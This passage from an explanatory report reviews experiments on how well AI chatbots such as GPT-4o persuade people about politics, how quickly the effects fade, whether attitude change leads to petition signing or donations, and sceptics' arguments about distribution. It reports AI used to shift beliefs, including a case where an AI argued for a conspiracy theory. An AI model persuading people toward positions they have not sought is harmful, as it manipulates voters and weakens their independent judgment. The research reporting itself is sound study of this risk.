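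The effects of AI also fade. A month after talking to GPT-4o, people in the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues retained between 36% and 42% of the immediate change. In the comparison with experts, about two thirds of the participants answered again 5 to 10 months after the conversations. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

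The AI's lead over the humans shrank from between five and six points to 1.5. An effect of nearly two points is still large most of a year after one short conversation, and it suggests that people weren't just being polite to the researchers. But the effect on donations was no longer detectable after four and a half months.

A campaign could schedule its conversations shortly before a vote, so that their effect has no time to fade. But rival messages are most common then, and in general elections human campaigns gain little from late contact. In nearly all the AI experiments, participants heard from only one side. In one exception, a study by Costello and colleagues, a correction more than undid the effect of the AI's case for a conspiracy theory.

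If both sides of a campaign had equally good AI, the effects might largely cancel out. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies supplying the models would then have considerable power, because they could decide which positions their models argue for.

Changing what people think also doesn't always change what they do. In the petition experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that people's sense of having learned something was closely related to changes in their attitudes (a correlation of 0.87 across conditions) but not to signing (−0.15). Eight strategies raised the share who signed by 16 to 24 points, and giving information about the issue raised it least. The AI's ability to produce facts quickly may therefore be less useful for getting people to act than for changing their attitudes. Information about the action itself can still help, as in the donation experiment, where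 the AI explained what a small gift would achieve.

All these actions were easy. Signing took a name and an email address, and the donations came out of a bonus people had just received. When people could raise money by clicking up to 100 times, the AI added only 2.3 clicks on average, and the effect was no longer significant without one of the eight petitions. Nobody has shown that a short conversation with a chatbot can get people to do something that takes a lot of time or money.

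### The sceptics' case

Before the 2024 elections, many commentators predicted that generative AI would flood voters with convincing falsehoods. In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) conclude that this didn't happen and that traditional sources of influence mattered far more. They also argue that voters' social and economic circumstances outweigh anything AI writes. They see the alarm as one of many recurring panics about technology, and think it distracts from more serious threats such as voter disenfranchisement.

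Simon and Altay gave another reason in a 2024 article with Keegan McBride, reprinted in Government Technology. They argued that new information usually changes people's beliefs only slightly and rarely changes their behaviour. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* argues that producing misinformation was never the main difficulty. AI makes it cheaper to create but not to distribute.

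The newer experiments weaken the claim about small effects. A shift of 13 or 14 points isn't small, and the petition and donation experiments changed behaviour as well as opinions. The AI also beat the best human persuaders the researchers could recruit, which no study had shown when Simon and Altay wrote.

But the sceptics' point about distribution still stands, because everyone in these experiments was paid to take part. The small trial on Meta, the closest thing here to a test in ordinary life, supports their point. Hackenburg and colleagues also accept it, and expect differences in exposure to matter more than differences in persuasiveness.

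The 2024 elections also provide limited evidence about chatbots that argue with voters one at a time. Campaigns and covert influence operations now reportedly use AI for two-way text conversations, and counting deepfakes can't measure the effect of those conversations. A campaign could measure it in a field experiment by having an AI text a randomly chosen half of its contact list, then comparing how the two halves voted, including everyone who never replied.
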